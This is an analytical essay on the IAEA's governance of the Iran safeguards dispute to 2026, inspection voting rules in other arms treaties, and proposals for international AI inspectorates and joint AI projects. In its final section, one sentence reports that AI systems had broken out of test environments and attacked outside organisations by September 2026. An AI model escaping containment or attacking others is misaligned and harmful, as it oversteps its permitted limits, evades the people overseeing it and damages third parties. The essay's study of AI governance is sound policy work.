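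The National's *Rafael Grossi hits out at 'absent' UN in global wars* (2026) reported that Iran accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse to attack. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later reminded the Board's members that the attack had come less than 24 hours after their vote. Israel could hardly have planned a twelve-day air campaign in that time, and the resolution had expressly supported talks between Iran and the United States. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend in public. Neither Grossi nor the Board could control how other governments used what they wrote, and the alternative was to withhold findings about undeclared uranium in case someone acted on them.

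### The Cairo arrangement

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. Grossi replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He had told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violated the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute.

He then negotiated an agreement with Araghchi, which they signed in Cairo on 9 September. It set out procedures for inspections and notifications covering all of Iran's declared facilities and material, including what had been bombed. Unlike the 2007 work plan, which limited what the Agency could ask, the Cairo text was meant to apply the existing safeguards agreement in circumstances it had not been drafted for. The next day France, Germany and Britain supported his efforts in a statement, published by the UK government as *NPT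 Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), but also raised the report that the Board still had to make to the Security Council.

Later that month the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force. The three European governments had used the "snapback" procedure, under which a party to the deal could restore the old resolutions without a new decision by the Board. Iran, Russia and China deny that the procedure was valid.

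By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the Board (IAEA, 2025). They had not been to the bombed plants or seen the stock of enriched uranium. The next day the Board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

Davenport (2025) writes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the vote prompted Iran to cancel the agreement. If so, the Board's politics undid one that its own Director General had negotiated and that had produced some inspections. The resolution's sponsors could answer that Iran had ten weeks to account for its uranium and did not. The return of sanctions had already given Iran a reason to leave the agreement before the Board met, so the vote may have been more the occasion for leaving than the cause.

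In its November resolution, the Board went further than in any earlier one in telling the Director General what to write. It asked for a report before each quarterly meeting, with a copy to the Security Council, and told him to "ensure" that the report included the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of Iran's uranium, and the country's centrifuge inventories. The request was reasonable, but Grossi did not have these facts and could only report each quarter that Iran had not provided them.

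### War, and the referral of September 2026

On 29 January 2026 the Agency warned Iran by letter that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. Grossi's next report, on 27 February, drew attention to Isfahan, where Iran had stored much of its highly enriched uranium. The report came out during talks between Iran and the United States, according to the Express Tribune's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan*. War began on 28 February. The first strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli forces again attacked nuclear sites.

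Grossi told a special session of the Board on 2 March that the Agency was focusing on possible radiological emergencies and had so far detected no rise in radiation. In its annual safeguards report for 2025, the Secretariat drew no conclusion about the declared material in Iran that it could not verify.

The 2025 finding had concerned old traces and Iran's refusal to explain them, but the urgent problem was now uranium that Iran had declared and the Agency had measured. The Agency estimated that just before the first attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. By now, the usual one-month limit for checking such material had long passed.

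On 10 June 2026 the Board told Iran to provide complete information on its nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. In the same resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board threatened to take up the delayed report to the Security Council. On 1 September Grossi reported Iran's "continued refusal to engage the Agency", and on 9 September the Board asked him to send its resolutions to all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

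| Date | The Board's decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | Requests the assessment | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Demands information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Refers Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The Board made the non-compliance finding in June 2025, and the June 2026 resolution only recalls it. An October 2026 account by the Arms Control Association wrongly dates the finding to June 2026.

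Russia, China and Niger voted against both 2026 resolutions. The Board had the same members for both votes, in June and on 9 September, before the yearly change of members. At least two members must therefore have moved from abstaining in June to voting in favour in September. Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Board's membership had changed.

The Board waited 454 days between finding Iran in non-compliance and referring it, compared with 133 in 2005–2006. The earlier delay had won Russia's and China's support, but both opposed the new referral, and either can veto action by the Security Council. According to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, concrete measures were unlikely. The old sanctions were already back, so this referral added less pressure on Iran than the one in 2006.

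### Was a technical matter made political?

After the referral, the American ambassador, Wells Griffith, said on behalf of the four sponsors that it was necessary to show that "safeguards obligations are not optional". The sponsors' legal case is strong. Iran's agreement remains in force, and by the Board's own wording in 2025, its finding required a report to the Council. The sponsors can also cite the Director General's repeated statements that no current technical reason prevented inspectors from reaching the damaged facilities, as they did at the November 2026 Board meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

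Their position is much weaker in another respect, because one of the four, the United States, had bombed those facilities. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, called the June 2026 resolution an "inversion of accountability", according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. In his view, the United States had driven the inspectors out and was now holding their absence against Iran. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Russia, China and Iran jointly argued that the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter".

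That last argument does not fit the Statute very well, because a non-compliance finding made by governments will always be partly political. The complaint would be serious if Grossi had shaped his facts to suit the sponsors, or if the Board had gone beyond those facts, but the Board's June 2025 finding follows his assessment closely. The three governments also called his recent reports political, but their reported objections were mostly about the sanctions resolutions and the attacks, and did not show that he had got a measurement wrong.

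Iran has a better argument about the report the Board demanded after the attacks, which was to give the locations of Iran's surviving uranium. The report would go to 35 governments, including the United States, which had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. Few governments would willingly supply what might be a list of targets. The confidentiality rule in safeguards agreements exists for concerns of this kind, although it was meant mainly to protect commercial secrets.

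Still, this would justify protecting the information, not refusing to provide any. Iran could have given it to the Secretariat in confidence and insisted that the Board receive only a verified total. It could have negotiated something like that under the Cairo agreement, which it ended instead. Pezeshkian told Fox News in September 2026 that Iran was willing to accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic settlement. This position treats a legal duty as something to trade, but it is also what one would expect from a government that has been attacked twice during negotiations.

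Grossi's position falls between the two camps. He condemns attacks on nuclear sites, and he insists that Iran's duties still apply. In his report of 13 November 2026, he acknowledged that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but said the Agency could not conclude that there had been no diversion, which leaves open whether any occurred. Tabnak likewise told its Iranian readers that the report did not prove that material had gone towards a weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes Grossi's appeal for "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

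He repeated the appeal when the Board met on 18 November. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The Agency had never inspected the new enrichment plant at Isfahan and did not know exactly where it was. Grossi had said in October that there was no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged facilities, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Gharibabadi had said a few days earlier that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

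Gradual steps are risky for the Agency because a state that gets credit for opening one harmless site has less reason to open the next. The sponsors' demand for full access avoids this risk, but by November 2026 it had produced no access to the bombed sites.

### The Director General runs for Secretary-General

On 26 November 2025, six days after Iran ended the Cairo agreement, Argentina nominated Grossi to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General from January 2027. He stayed in charge of the IAEA while he campaigned. The Security Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and that candidate needs at least nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member.

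All five permanent members of the Security Council also sit on the Board of Governors. The United States, Britain and France backed the resolutions on Iran, and Russia and China opposed them. Grossi reports to these governments and sometimes has to report on their own actions. Russia has occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant since 2022, and the United States bombed Iranian facilities that his inspectors were supposed to check.

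No single government could block ElBaradei when he sought a third term in 2005. But if a Director General runs for UN Secretary-General, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto him. The Statute bars him from taking outside instructions, but it does not stop him from wanting a job that depends on those governments' approval.

Grossi's campaign also gave him a personal interest in being seen as a successful mediator. At a campaign event in London in May 2026, he said the UN was absent from the world's major conflicts and offered his own experience as proof that it could play a role. A breakthrough with Iran would have helped his case. But he was already negotiating step-by-step arrangements, such as the Cairo agreement, before Argentina nominated him. His reports on Iran also stayed severe throughout the campaign, although two governments with vetoes objected to them.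 No public evidence shows that he softened a finding to win a vote, but this would be hard to detect because a softened report looks much like a cautious one.

The sharpest criticism followed Grossi's proposal in November 2026 to make Alexei Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator, one of his deputies. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called this "categorically unacceptable" and linked the choice to Grossi's candidacy. Ukraine had already sanctioned Ferapontov for helping Russia try to legitimise its occupation of the Zaporizhzhya plant. Greenpeace wrote to the Board that giving Russia a senior post would seriously damage the Agency's independence.

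La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reports Grossi's reply that appointments were within the Director General's powers, that he had chosen a professional who happened to be Russian, and that it was a mistake to draw geopolitical conclusions. He was right about his powers. The Statute requires him to put competence first, and Russians have long held senior posts at the Agency. But Sybiha had said that his objection was not about nationality, and Grossi did not address Ferapontov's own connection to the Zaporizhzhya plant, which the Agency monitors. Grossi could have avoided much of the suspicion by taking leave for the campaign, though the Agency would then have had an acting head during a war.

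The Council held secret straw polls in which members could "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate or express no opinion. In August Grossi came third, with seven votes for and six against, according to Rioja24's *Rafael Grossi se posiciona como candidato clave para liderar la ONU*. On 16 October the permanent members used red ballots for the first time, and two of them voted against him. ABC News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026) reported that two also opposed each of his two main rivals. Early in November he reached second place, with nine votes for and four against.

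Grossi's support then fell. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight, including three permanent members, discouraged him. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Nobody outside the Council knows which governments turned against Grossi, or whether they did so because of Iran, Ukraine or something else. In early December the Council still had no agreed candidate, and diplomats were discussing a caretaker for January, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV.

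## What the cases show about the division of authority

Blix, ElBaradei, Amano and Grossi all served as Director General under the same Statute, but they used the post very differently. The usual description of the Agency, that the Board makes policy and the Director General runs operations, is too coarse to explain why. By Findlay's count, the Secretariat had reported eight states to the Board by 2015 for breaking their safeguards agreements, and the Board found six of them in non-compliance. The table covers all eight, the later dispute with Iran, and two cases that involved no accusations.

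| Case | Who began the action | Who established the facts | Who judged | How long it took | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Security Council | Director General's Action Team | Board | 106 days from the Council's order to referral | The Agency dismantled the programme |
| Romania, 1992 | Romania | Secretariat | Board | 49 days from request to report | Referral for information |
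| North Korea, 1993 | Director General | Secretariat, helped by American images | Board | 51 days from request to referral | No access and no sanctions |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Security Council | Secretariat | Security Council, which stayed divided | 119 days from resolution 1441 to the report of 7 March | Invasion |
| Iran, 2002–06 | Director General | Secretariat | Board | About 41 months from first question to referral | Sanctions |
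| Libya, 2003–04 | Libya | Secretariat | Board | About three months | Referral for information |
| South Korea, 2004 | South Korea | Secretariat | Board, without a finding | Under a year | No referral |
| Egypt, 2004–05 | Secretariat | Secretariat | Board, without a finding | Under two years | No referral |
| Syria, 2008–11 | Director General | Secretariat, helped by governments' images | Board | Three years from first announcement to referral | No Council action |
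| Iran's past weapons work, 2011–15 | Director General | Secretariat, partly from intelligence | Board, without a new finding | Four years from annex to closure | Closed file |
| State-level concept, 2005–14 | Secretariat | No facts about a state at issue | Board, which took note | Nine years from first use of the name | Method kept, with written limits |
| Fuel bank, 2006–19 | NTI, a private donor | No request to examine | Board, which set the conditions | 13 years from offer to first uranium | No known use |
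| Iran, 2018–26 | Secretariat, then the Board | Secretariat | Board | 203 days from ordering the assessment to the finding, then 454 to referral | No access to the bombed plants |

The times are only loosely comparable because they are measured from different starting points. The case of Libya's secret weapons programme took three months and that of Syria's bombed reactor took three years, because Libya, unlike Syria, wanted the inspectors to learn the facts. The gravity of the breaches does not explain the difference.

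### Five powers, not two

The distinction between policy and operations groups together five separate powers: setting objectives, choosing methods, starting an intrusive step, judging compliance and imposing consequences. The Board and the Director General hold some of these powers much more securely than others.

Governments set the objectives, usually through the Board. The Board approved the Additional Protocol and the fuel bank's conditions, and in November 2024 it chose the questions for Grossi's assessment of Iran. In Iraq, the Security Council took over the power to set objectives. The Secretariat also exercises some of that power when it ranks technical objectives under the State-level concept, but a Board majority could change the ranking.

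The Director General's authority is most secure over the choice of methods. Russia and its supporters objected loudly to the State-level concept and obtained assurances, but the Secretariat kept its method. Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, describes a bargain in which international staff respect member states' sovereignty and act impartially, and governments leave them fairly free to manage their own work. He cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons, as a case where governments did not leave staff this freedom. In the OPCW's early years, its Executive Council of 41 member states tried to micromanage the staff, which contributed to a financial crisis four years after the organisation began.

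The people who control inspection methods also largely control the facts, and staff well below the Director General make some of the important choices. According to Findlay, the head of safeguards sends the Director General a monthly list of discrepancies and anomalies, most of them minor. In the North Korean case, the first difference inspectors found was 60 grams, and the Secretariat did not normally treat anything under 100 grams as a discrepancy. Heinonen, then an inspector, wanted to tell Blix anyway because North Korea had been evasive, and the safeguards staff did so after a long debate. A dispute that reached the Security Council therefore began with officials deciding to report a difference below their usual threshold, and the Board would have known nothing about it if they had decided otherwise.

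The Board has equally firm control over judging compliance. It made every formal finding in the table, and no Director General has made one. Findlay compares these proceedings to an impeachment, in which "the language is judicial but the proceedings are political". He also points out that India, Israel and Pakistan can sit on the Board and judge compliance with agreements made under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which none of them has joined. An inspected state might well object to being judged by them, but the Director General would be a poor substitute because he would be ruling on a case that his own staff had built.

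Neither the Board nor the Director General has much power over consequences, which belong mainly to the Security Council. Findlay says one of the Council's "tricks" is to hand a difficult case back to the inspectors and demand more verification. The Council came close to doing this in 1993, when it asked Blix to keep consulting North Korea, which had already refused him.

The Statute ties the Board's findings closely to consequences, and this has distorted the findings. If a finding must lead to a referral, a government that opposes the referral has a reason to vote against the finding, whatever it thinks of the evidence. Findlay similarly argues that automatic penalties may make states hesitate to "convict". In 2003 the Europeans held back a finding against Iran because they were negotiating with it. In 2005 and again in 2025 the Board made its finding first and postponed the referral, so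 it could record the finding before its members had agreed on what to do next.

The power to start an intrusive step shifted most with circumstances. The Security Council used it in Iraq, Romania invited inspectors in, and Blix made a formal request to North Korea. In Syria, nobody requested a special inspection. The Director General has the legal right to request one even where a state has no Additional Protocol, but whether he does has depended on his evidence and on how much support he expected from the Board.

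### Who has to win the vote?

The Chemical Weapons Convention allocates the power to start an inspection differently. Under its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is in order and begins preparations at once. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority of all its members (31 of 41). The accusing and accused states do not vote, and the Council may stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

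The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force, reverses the default by allowing an inspection only if the Executive Council approves it. The text in the Centre for International Law's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) gives the accused state up to 72 hours to explain itself after the Director-General asks. The Council, which will have 51 members, must decide within 96 hours of the inspection request, with at least 30 votes needed for approval. Again, the two states concerned do not vote. Findlay calls the chemical weapons rule a "red light" procedure and the test-ban rule a "green light" one.

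Suppose one country accuses another of a serious breach, and both sit on the council that decides whether to inspect. Of the members who may vote, about 46 per cent want an inspection, 23 per cent oppose it, and the rest abstain to avoid offending anyone. The last column applies the same split to an IAEA Board vote on demanding access, in which the two countries may also vote.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | IAEA Board |
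|---|---|---|---|
| Members who may vote | 39 of 41 | 49 of 51 | 35 of 35 |
| For, against, abstaining | 18, 9, 12 | 23, 11, 15 | 16, 8, 11 |
| What the rule requires | 31 votes to stop it | 30 votes to start it | More votes for than against |
| Result | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection | Board demands access |

In all three bodies the supporters outnumber the opponents by about two to one, but under the test-ban treaty they lose unless they win over seven of the 15 abstainers within four days. Under the chemical weapons rule the opponents would fail even if every abstainer joined them, because they would have only 21 votes. An abstention therefore helps a challenge inspection go ahead under the chemical weapons rule but helps block an inspection under the test-ban treaty. Nine members can save a challenge inspection by not voting to stop it, and 20 can prevent a test-ban inspection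 by not voting for it.

Each default has a reasonable defence. A red light stops the accused state's friends from blocking an inspection and gives the state little time to hide anything. A green light protects a state from having to open a sensitive site because one rival has asked. The test-ban treaty uses both defaults, at different stages of an inspection. An inspection under way continues past its first progress report unless 26 of the 51 members vote to end it. If the inspectors then want to drill, which is more intrusive, they need 26 votes in favour.

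There is little evidence of how either rule works in practice. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection, so the Executive Council never had to decide whether to stop one. After allegations of chemical attacks in Syria, the OPCW's Director-General agreed a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government, and the Council later endorsed it, as Findlay describes. The test-ban rule has never been used because it cannot operate until the treaty enters into force. The treaty's provisional organisation, the CTBTO, has reported publicly on North Korea's nuclear tests, but it used data from its monitoring stations rather than inspections.

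The rule most favourable to inspection has thus produced no inspections, which suggests that the vote was not the main obstacle. Under both treaties only a state can request an inspection, so a government must accuse another by name and support the charge with information. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, the accuser may have to pay some of the costs under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty text published by the CTBTO allows the Council to temporarily suspend such an accuser's right to request inspections and its right to sit on the Council.

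The IAEA's Director General can request a special inspection on the whole Agency's behalf and faces no such penalty. Findlay writes that the IAEA Secretariat has much greater authority than its counterparts to seek and conduct a special inspection without the Board. This is right about seeking one, but a state with an ordinary safeguards agreement can refuse the inspection, and the Director General then needs the Board. The other two treaties oblige every member in advance to admit the inspectors once an inspection has cleared the Council. Anyone designing a new inspectorate, for AI or anything else, would have to settle who may request an inspection and whether the state must admit the inspectors, as well as how the council votes.

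### How much authority does the Secretariat have?

Scholars disagree about whether the Secretariat has acquired power of its own or only borrows it from governments. In *Controlling “the Absolute Weapon”* (2012), the political scientist Robert L. Brown takes the first view. He defines authority as the power to issue rules and commands "with which other actors expect they must comply", and argues that the IAEA had begun to acquire it by the late 1990s. He later developed the argument in a book, *Nuclear Authority*.

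Brown starts from delegation, in which a principal gives an agent resources and some freedom to do a job. Governments delegate to the Agency because it makes their promises more believable, consistently favours technical solutions, and stays out of their quarrels. Its authority grows if they continue to need this and it continues to provide it. Brown thinks the cases of Iraq in 2002–03 and Libya strengthened the Agency, while North Korea and Iran raise doubts. His book covers the years up to 2013, according to an Air University Press review also titled *Nuclear Authority*, so it does not cover the 2015 settlement with Iran or the present dispute.

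Findlay gives good evidence for part of this theory. Staff in Vienna know far more about safeguards than most member governments do. Most members of the CTBTO choose not to receive all of its monitoring data because they could not analyse it. Confidentiality widens the knowledge gap at the IAEA.

But Findlay also thinks that international organisations are ultimately "no match" for the most powerful states, and that a secretariat must not lose a major power's confidence completely. José Bustani, the OPCW's Director-General, lost his post in 2002, one year into his second term. An international tribunal later ruled in his favour, though Findlay leaves open whether his removal was political interference or a justified dismissal. The IAEA has similar reasons for caution, since the United States was paying about 25 per cent of its regular budget in 2021, according to FDD (2021), a Washington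 research institute.

Hibbs puts more weight on the Board's politics. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from September 2011 described Amano as weak beside the major powers and a group of politicised developing countries, and expected a few states to decide every important matter. In 2020 Hibbs warned that differences between Russia and the United States on the Board might hinder verification in Iran.

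Iraq in 2003 best supports Brown's view. ElBaradei contradicted the United States just before the war and, unlike Bustani, kept his job when Washington turned against him. The Secretariat's success in keeping the State-level concept also supports Brown's view. North Korea partly supports it, since Blix made his request before the Board had met, although he needed American pictures to make it.

Several other cases fit Findlay and Hibbs better. Inspectors had extraordinary access to Iraq in 1991 because the Security Council ordered it. Findlay adds that the United States at first hesitated to give the IAEA that work, fearing that Iraq and its friends on the Board would interfere. The compromise was to put the Action Team under Blix personally. That showed some confidence in Blix, but the leading states still decided who would do the job and on what terms. They also decided when Iran's case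 would go to the Council in 2006, and their 2015 agreement set the timetable for ending the investigation into its past weapons work. The lack of a request in Syria also looks more like caution about the Board than independent authority.

Brown's definition of authority is too demanding for his own best case. ElBaradei's findings of 2003 were correct, but the governments preparing to invade Iraq did not think they had to act on them. North Korea, Syria and Iran likewise acted as if they had a choice, and refused requests from the Secretariat. The Secretariat has gained a narrower authority over facts. The Board has often delayed acting on the Secretariat's findings or avoided naming them, but it did not vote in any of these cases that a measurement was wrong.

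Divisions among the leading states probably helped ElBaradei in 2003, but they left the Syrian referral without result and make action on the latest Iranian referral unlikely. Hibbs (2020), in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom*, records an early stage of the Iranian dispute, after the first samples had pointed to undeclared uranium. Western governments supported the Secretariat in pressing for an explanation. Russia objected to making the matter a priority, an objection to how the Agency should respond to the sample results rather than to the chemical analysis.

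## Proposals for international AI bodies: who directs and who operates

People who ask for an "IAEA for AI" can mean either of two organisations. One would inspect AI developers, as safeguards inspectors visit nuclear plants that others own. The other would build an advanced AI system and run it for its member states. The IAEA is a natural model for an inspectorate but a poor one for a builder, since it bought even the uranium in its fuel bank rather than producing it. The closer nuclear precedent for a builder is the Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946.

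Governments in charge of an inspectorate decide what developers must declare, which breaches are serious and what should follow a breach. Governments in charge of a joint AI project also decide what to build, how fast to build it, who may use it and when to stop. The conduct of the staff matters more in a joint project too, because its operators control the AI system itself, whereas inspectors who exceed their powers learn something they should not know.

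Anyone designing either organisation has to settle who sits on its governing body and how they vote, who appoints the technical head, what that person may decide alone, and who may halt development. Much of the public debate has instead been about what the organisation should do.

### Two proposals from 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of Superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful AI projects. They proposed an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. It would cover only projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, and would leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries.

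The power to restrict deployment would exceed the IAEA's powers, since its inspectors cannot order a plant to close. But OpenAI's leaders did not say which states would govern the authority, how they would vote or who would run it. In the same post, they also suggested that governments might set up a single project for many existing AI efforts to join, but people remembered the proposal for an inspectorate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 scholarly works, cites OpenAI's call as an example of borrowing from nuclear governance. People who want a joint project to build AI more often cite the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory.

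In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly human abilities in every area.) Member states would ban all other advanced AI development, jointly support the consortium and share the benefits. Companies could still make narrower AI systems.

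The MAGIC paper leaves aside whether a ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it. That is a reasonable limit for a short paper, but the missing rules matter more because MAGIC would have a monopoly. Its members could stop advanced development everywhere by deciding to stop their own, provided the ban held. But if MAGIC's operators hid a problem from the members, no rival laboratory would be there to notice. MAGIC would also depend on an inspectorate to enforce the ban, even though its own purpose is to build AI.

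### Belfield keeps the inspector and the builder apart

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that could work together. Two of them match the two meanings of an "IAEA for AI".

The first institution is national regulation. A company would notify its government before using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model, a threshold that would rise over time. Later it might need approval before training and again before release. National regulators should refuse a training run unless they are assured that its risks are low enough, and should halt one that breaks the rules.

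The second is an International AI Agency, which would develop common standards, monitor whether developers followed them, and promote research and access to AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits, and to try out data centre inspections only in its fifth phase. He notes that the IAEA's own early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

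Some of the monitoring could be done remotely. Under one technique that Belfield cites, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. This would protect trade secrets better than a visit, because the auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give the agency some force by letting states import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their national regulation. Certification would thus resemble a finding of compliance with the penalty for failure fixed in advance. Governments would find it hard to ignore, but they would also have a strong reason to fight over each certificate. The agency's three tasks do not determine whether its staff or its member states would have the last word in these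 disputes.

Belfield's fourth institution, a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies, would build the AI. It would start with a pilot project, expand gradually, absorb the remaining projects and eventually reach agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at a few heavily secured sites. He argues that such a project could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or country.

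Separating the two bodies is sensible because a builder that inspected itself would have a conflict of interest. But the separation would reassure China less if the United States led the project and also had a large say in the agency. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead, and they explain the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan this way. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase, when the lead would be largest.

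Other proposals would have the inspectorate check governments and leave governments to oversee companies. Belfield contrasts his agency with the International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions, roughly as the UN's civil aviation body does. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* suggests an international body to audit national safety rules, possibly with market access as a reward for compliance. Such a body could operate with fewer inspectors, but it would have to rely on each national regulator to find out what companies in its country were doing.

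### Intelsat: votes in proportion to investment

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that the Manhattan Project and CERN are misleading precedents because states will use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. They prefer Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Intelsat worked, and they think the United States gained more by sharing the system than it would have by acting alone.

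Intelsat is a useful precedent because its rules covered most questions of who directs and who operates, and its members changed those rules after trying them. At first Comsat, an American company, had 61 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes and at least another 12.5 per cent, so Comsat had to win over some partners, but the partners could decide nothing against it. Comsat also managed the satellites, and European governments in particular resented that the largest owner was also the operator.

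The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, gave Intelsat a Board of Governors and a Director General, the same titles the IAEA uses. The Board directed the organisation. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, which depended on how much they used the satellites, but no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes. The Board appointed the Director General, subject to confirmation by an assembly in which each government had one vote. He answered to the Board for management, and his international staff took over Comsat's role in stages.

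A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share. If the United States held 40 per cent of the votes on a board of 20, the other 19 governors would have only 60 per cent and could not pass a decision by the first route. But 17 of them could still overrule the United States by the second. A member with a large stake thus got far more influence than it would have on the IAEA's Board, though not quite a veto.

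Weighted votes might persuade the United States to take part in a joint AI project. It would be unlikely to put its best AI laboratories under a board where its vote counted the same as that of a member contributing almost nothing. But weighted votes would leave smaller members with little influence unless they could form a near-unanimous bloc.

The comparison between Intelsat and a joint AI project fails in two places. Intelsat didn't need a rule for stopping work on a satellite that was becoming dangerous, so it offers little guidance on who should be able to halt a training run at short notice. The Soviet Union also stayed out and set up a rival system, Intersputnik. Two satellite networks could coexist without much harm, but a rival AI project outside the agreement might be what the members feared.

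### A draft treaty that stops development first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In 2025 its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report that contains a draft treaty. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members agreed not to train large new models, and a technical body would verify their compliance. The proposal does not include a joint project to build AI.

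The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the proposed limit, and companies have since trained much larger models. States would have to track AI chips and let others verify how the chips were used. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

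In most schemes, somebody has to decide to halt a training run. Under the MIRI draft, the parties would make that decision when they joined, and a run above the limit would be a violation whoever approved it. This would avoid delays like those of the IAEA's Board over referrals. Somebody would still have to lower the limit as researchers find ways to get more capability from less computing, a technical assessment with large political consequences. Deciding which research is dangerous would be harder still, because a safety experiment and a step towards a stronger model can look alike.

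MIRI's team concedes that technical progress could weaken its proposed agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist. The proposal also requires the most cooperation from the United States and China, which have the most to give up.

### The calls of autumn 2026

By September 2026 AI systems had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, and the idea of an international body had spread from research papers to heads of government. On 17 September Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Ahmet Üzümcü formerly directed the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, belongs to the Elders, a group of former leaders that asked for an international AI safety body in May 2023.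 After the Seoul AI summit of 2024, she repeated that request in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*.

Four days later the Finnish president's office released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an initiative of President Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. The first 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

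The statement calls for an inspectorate at most. In about 300 words, it includes nothing on the institution's governing body, voting, head or any power to halt development. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the statement leaves open what they could do at the meeting and what the threshold is, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. This vagueness probably helped to attract signatures, since a government could sign without accepting any inspector.

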